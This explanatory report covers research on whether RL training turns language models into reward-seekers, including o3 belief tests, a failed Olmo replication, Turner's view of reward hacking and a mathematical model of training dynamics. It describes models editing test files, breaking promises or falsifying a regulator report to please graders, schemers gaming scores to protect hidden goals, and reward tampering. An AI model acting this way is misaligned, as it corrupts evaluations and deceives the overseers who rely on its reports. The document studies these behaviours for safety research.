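|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before training on any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing made little difference, perhaps because the model already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty, however, almost stopped the model from breaking its promise. Both sets of documents pushed the early checkpoint well below its usual rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect this was because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

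In a second task, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader again made a small difference early in training and a large one later. All this evidence about how reward-seeking changes over training comes from a single run of one model.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that the research organisation Redwood Research had trained to *reward-hack*, meaning to get high scores by cheating. Redwood had rewarded the models for passing unit tests without checking how they passed, and both had learned to edit the files containing the tests. On short Python tasks, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader for one style feature, comprehensions, from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

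The documents didn't mention editing test files, so gpt-oss-120b had probably learned something more general than how to edit them. Few people would expect a model to change its coding style to suit the grader if it had only learned to edit test files.

### Reward for its own sake or for something else

A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, which would make it a terminal reward-seeker. Or it might seek approval instrumentally, for example because low scores would lead to changes in its parameters and it has some other goal to protect. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish the two, because the experiment changes what earns approval but not what approval leads to. If both kinds of model learn that the grader prefers double quotation marks, both will use them.

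In principle, an "honest test" could distinguish a model that wants only reward in the present episode from one that is protecting a longer-term goal. Developers would credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful, and tell it that they would then train this behaviour out of it. The first kind of model would accept, while the second would have a reason to decline. According to a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, many people who saw o3's reasoning called it "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and worried less about it as a result. But late in this training, o3 reasoned at such length about the real purpose of any test that its transcripts could support nearly any interpretation.

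The difference matters to anyone trying to correct such a model. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests that an instrumental reward-seeker could respond to safety training by changing its beliefs about graders but not its underlying values. An instrumental reward-seeker would also come closer to protecting itself from its own training than the simulated foragers do.

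### A replication that failed

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3. RLVR is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answers. Olmo 3 suits this experiment because its developers documented its training thoroughly and released checkpoints from before and after RLVR.

This could mean that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce reward-seekers and that something about o3's training was unusual. OpenAI hasn't published enough about that training for a close comparison, but it was probably longer and more varied than Olmo's. Before reinforcement learning, Olmo learned from example answers and from comparisons between better and worse ones. This may have given it other motives that led to behavior that already earned enough reward.

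The documents may also have failed to change Olmo's beliefs in a way that affected its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own documents and training recipe extensively before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the set-up needs more work. They also trained all of o3's parameters on the documents, whereas vigji trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a model. The use of adapters can't be the whole explanation, since they were enough to reveal large gaps in gpt-oss-120b.

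Other work makes it unlikely that Olmo models simply cannot respond to how people test them. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often Olmo stated that it was being tested. Recognising a test is different from trying to please its grader, though it could make that easier. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a small Olmo model learned to reward-hack and also began to misbehave in other ways. Running the contrastive test on that model would be informative, because a null result would cast more doubt on the method or on its link to reward hacking.

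### Turner's reply about reward hacking

Turner distinguishes two kinds of behavior that are both called reward hacking. A model might try to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. Or it might solve its task in a way the designers didn't intend, such as by writing a program that contains the expected answers to the unit tests. People often cite reward hacking as proof that Turner was wrong and that language models do pursue reward, but Turner argues that nearly all the reward hacking observed so far is of the second kind, which the 2022 essay was not about.

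*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes a case that fits Turner's account well. Models had to work out a rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". After reinforcement learning, they listed each train's direction instead, and the grader accepted the list. The models did not need to desire reward for this to happen, because listing answers earned reward and the training updates therefore made it more common.

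Turner also cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude models gradually towards editing their own reward function. The models edited it in only 8 of 33,000 trials. A newer study, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, put models in four games with built-in loopholes, one of which involved tampering with the reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes. But even tampering could be a habit if training has rewarded it often enough.

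The results for o3 are harder to fit into Turner's second category. An answer with single quotation marks solves a programming task just as well as one with double quotation marks, so choosing the style the grader prefers doesn't exploit any flaw in the task. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise even though this left its assignment unfinished. A model whose only goal was to complete tasks by any available means would have broken the promise in both conditions. On these tasks, the late checkpoint was reward-seeking in the sense used in this report, because its beliefs about what was rewarded guided its actions.

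Turner's claim that trained agents won't mainly value reward for its own sake could still be true. Højmark and colleagues' belief tests measured whose preferences the model followed, not whether it would interfere with its score. The late checkpoint may treat the grader's preferences as information about what counts as doing the job properly, much as the colour-switching forager uses its counter to find out which berries to eat. Turner's proposed test requires a model to choose reward without task completion more than 70% of the time in varied situations, and also to try to influence the reward signal itself. The model must do this after ordinary training, without instructions or examples that taught it to maximise reward.

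The case of the odd number comes close to the first requirement, but it is a single hand-picked transcript. Turner now thinks such a system is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models may have learned from human text that clever AI systems always want reward, and may act that way themselves.

### Motives that training can't tell apart

If a model can earn the same reward from several motives, it would help to know which of them training will favour. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's *behavioral selection model* (2025) treats a trained system as a mixture of patterns that compete for influence over its actions. A pattern gains influence when the actions it produces cause it to be reinforced. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word "motivation" broadly enough to include even a tendency to close every bracket.

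Suppose a coding model has to pass ten tests, one of which is faulty and rejects the correct answer. A model that only wants to write correct code passes nine. Three other kinds of model could pass all ten:

- A *reward-seeker* passes the faulty test because passing earns reward.
- A *schemer* passes it because high scores keep its present motives in control of the model, which it needs for some later purpose.
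- A model with a *mixture of narrower motives* passes it because it likes to see tests succeed, whether or not they are correct. In other tasks, it might be guided by a liking for tidy code or for compliments.

As with the four descriptions of the forager, all three would get the same score, so the reward alone couldn't favour one over another. The designer's intended motive is at a disadvantage here because the grader has a flaw. If all ten tests were correct, the intended motive would score as well as the others.

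Reward-seekers are one kind of fitness-seeker, the term Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses for models that pursue being selected or something closely tied to it. A fitness-seeker might want, for example, reward for the whole episode or the return credited to its latest action. According to the article, reward-seekers are not special among fitness-seekers.

Developers sometimes tell a model during training that it may exploit a faulty test, hoping that training will reinforce a motive to follow instructions instead of a motive to seek reward. Puria (2026) warns in *Puria's Shortform* that this might reinforce the desire for reward anyway and tie it to some feature of the training environment. Developers couldn't tell from the model's scores alone which motive training had reinforced.

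A model that relies on narrow motives needs to learn a new one whenever it encounters an unfamiliar kind of grader, while a reward-seeker or a schemer needs only to work out what that grader rewards. If training includes just a few kinds of grader, however, a handful of narrow motives may be enough.

### A model of how variety could favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an essay from 2026, turns this idea into a simple mathematical model. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reward-seeking reasoning and those that don't. Let p be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, s the average reward of such attempts, and l the average reward of the rest. The expected reward is then

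J = p s + (1 − p) l

The essay calls l the *local skill* because it comes from habits that suit one environment and may not help elsewhere. Each of p, s and l is a *sigmoid* function of a hidden number, so it lies between 0 and 1. For example, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) approaches 1 as z rises and 0 as z falls.

If training follows the gradient of J, the push on each hidden number is proportional to

- for p: p (1 − p) (s − l)
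- for s: p s (1 − s)
- for l: (1 − p) l (1 − l)

Reward-seeking therefore spreads only while it gets more reward than the alternative. A skill improves faster the more often the model uses it, and improvement slows as the skill nears perfection. *Physics of RL* also gives each skill a *learnability*, which affects how fast it improves, and lets learning in one environment transfer to others.

Suppose 1% of attempts are reward-seeking at first and earn an average reward of 0.8, while the rest average 0.5. The push towards more reward-seeking is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.003. The push towards more local skill is 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.248, about 83 times as strong. In a single environment where both are equally learnable, local skill would probably catch up before reward-seeking had spread far.

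Suppose the model trains in many such environments at once, and the tendency to reason about reward carries over completely between them while local skills don't carry over at all. The pushes towards reward-seeking add up, so with about 83 environments their total would start out equal to the push towards a local skill. If only 0.1% of attempts were reward-seeking at first, it would take about 830. These figures apply only to the start of training, but the simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar pattern: the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for reward-seeking to win out. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

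The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, with nothing in between.
- A model can in principle reach a perfect score either way.
- Getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a model do it while thinking about reward.
- The effects of different environments on one another simply add up.
- Reward-seeking has an advantage on average, and transfers at least as well as local skills.

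The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. *Physics of RL* does not claim to have measured these quantities in a real model, but it suggests experiments in which researchers would set them deliberately. A reader of the essay objected that reward-seeking might depend on local skill, since knowing that the grader rewards a working program doesn't help a model that can't write one. If working out what the grader rewards also takes effort, improving the local skill directly may be more effective. The same reader pointed out that arithmetic transfers well too, so this isn't unique to reward-seeking.

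Other work supports the idea that training chooses among strategies a model already has. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning could teach models to apply different strategies from their earlier training data to different problems. Choosing among strategies sometimes contributed more to performance than improving them did. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* likewise finds that the solution a model learns can depend heavily on which strategies it tries first. This may partly explain the difference between o3 and Olmo, if o3 began with a stronger tendency to think about graders.

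### Measuring why a trait spreads

A trait can become more common during training for reasons that have little to do with the trait. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and long answers earn more reward. The model mentions the grader in 40% of its long answers and 10% of its short ones, but mentioning it makes no difference to the reward. If training raises the share of long answers from 50% to 70%, the share of answers that mention the grader will rise from 25% to 31%. Someone who only counted mentions might conclude that training had reinforced reward-seeking.

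Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common in training. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about these pressures with quantities that researchers can compare and test. The team verified it empirically across several reinforcement learning pipelines.

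Such measurements could help explain why o3's gaps grew. Højmark and colleagues' method can show that a checkpoint's beliefs about the grader affect its behavior, but not which tasks or rewards strengthened that effect. If developers could trace the change to a group of tasks with faulty graders, they could repair those graders instead of adding another round of safety training.

### What a wider range of worlds favours

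Varied training can give agents better goals, as researchers often expect. CoinRun agents were much more likely to pursue the coin when a few training levels put it somewhere unexpected, because running to the right no longer always worked. But an agent that seeks reward and correctly predicts what will be rewarded also does well in every new level. More variety can therefore stop agents from pursuing particular colours, places or objects without stopping them from pursuing reward.

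Suppose the forager trains on a hundred grids, and a different object gives reward on each: berries on one, pebbles on another, keys on a third. A liking for berries helps on only one grid in a hundred. A forager that tries each object and watches its counter can do well on every grid. If training produces that policy, the forager will have no lasting attachment to berries, pebbles or keys.

If each grid had a sign naming the right object, a forager that followed the signs would do as well on all hundred grids as one that sought reward. XLand agents trained in roughly this way. They received a description of the goal but couldn't observe the reward. The user's request is a language model's equivalent of the sign, so varied training could make the model better at following requests. Reward-seeking has an advantage when the request and the reward conflict, as when a faulty test rejects what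 the user asked for.

The advantage also depends on whether the model can work out what its grader rewards. Developers could try to make this harder by removing information about graders from its training text. Puria would probably endorse removing details of specific training environments, but thinks that removing general knowledge about graders could backfire. Models that seek high scores tend to follow automated graders' criteria literally, and seem to do this less when a human is judging them. If they knew less about automated graders, they might fail to tell the two situations apart and start interpreting people's requests just as literally.
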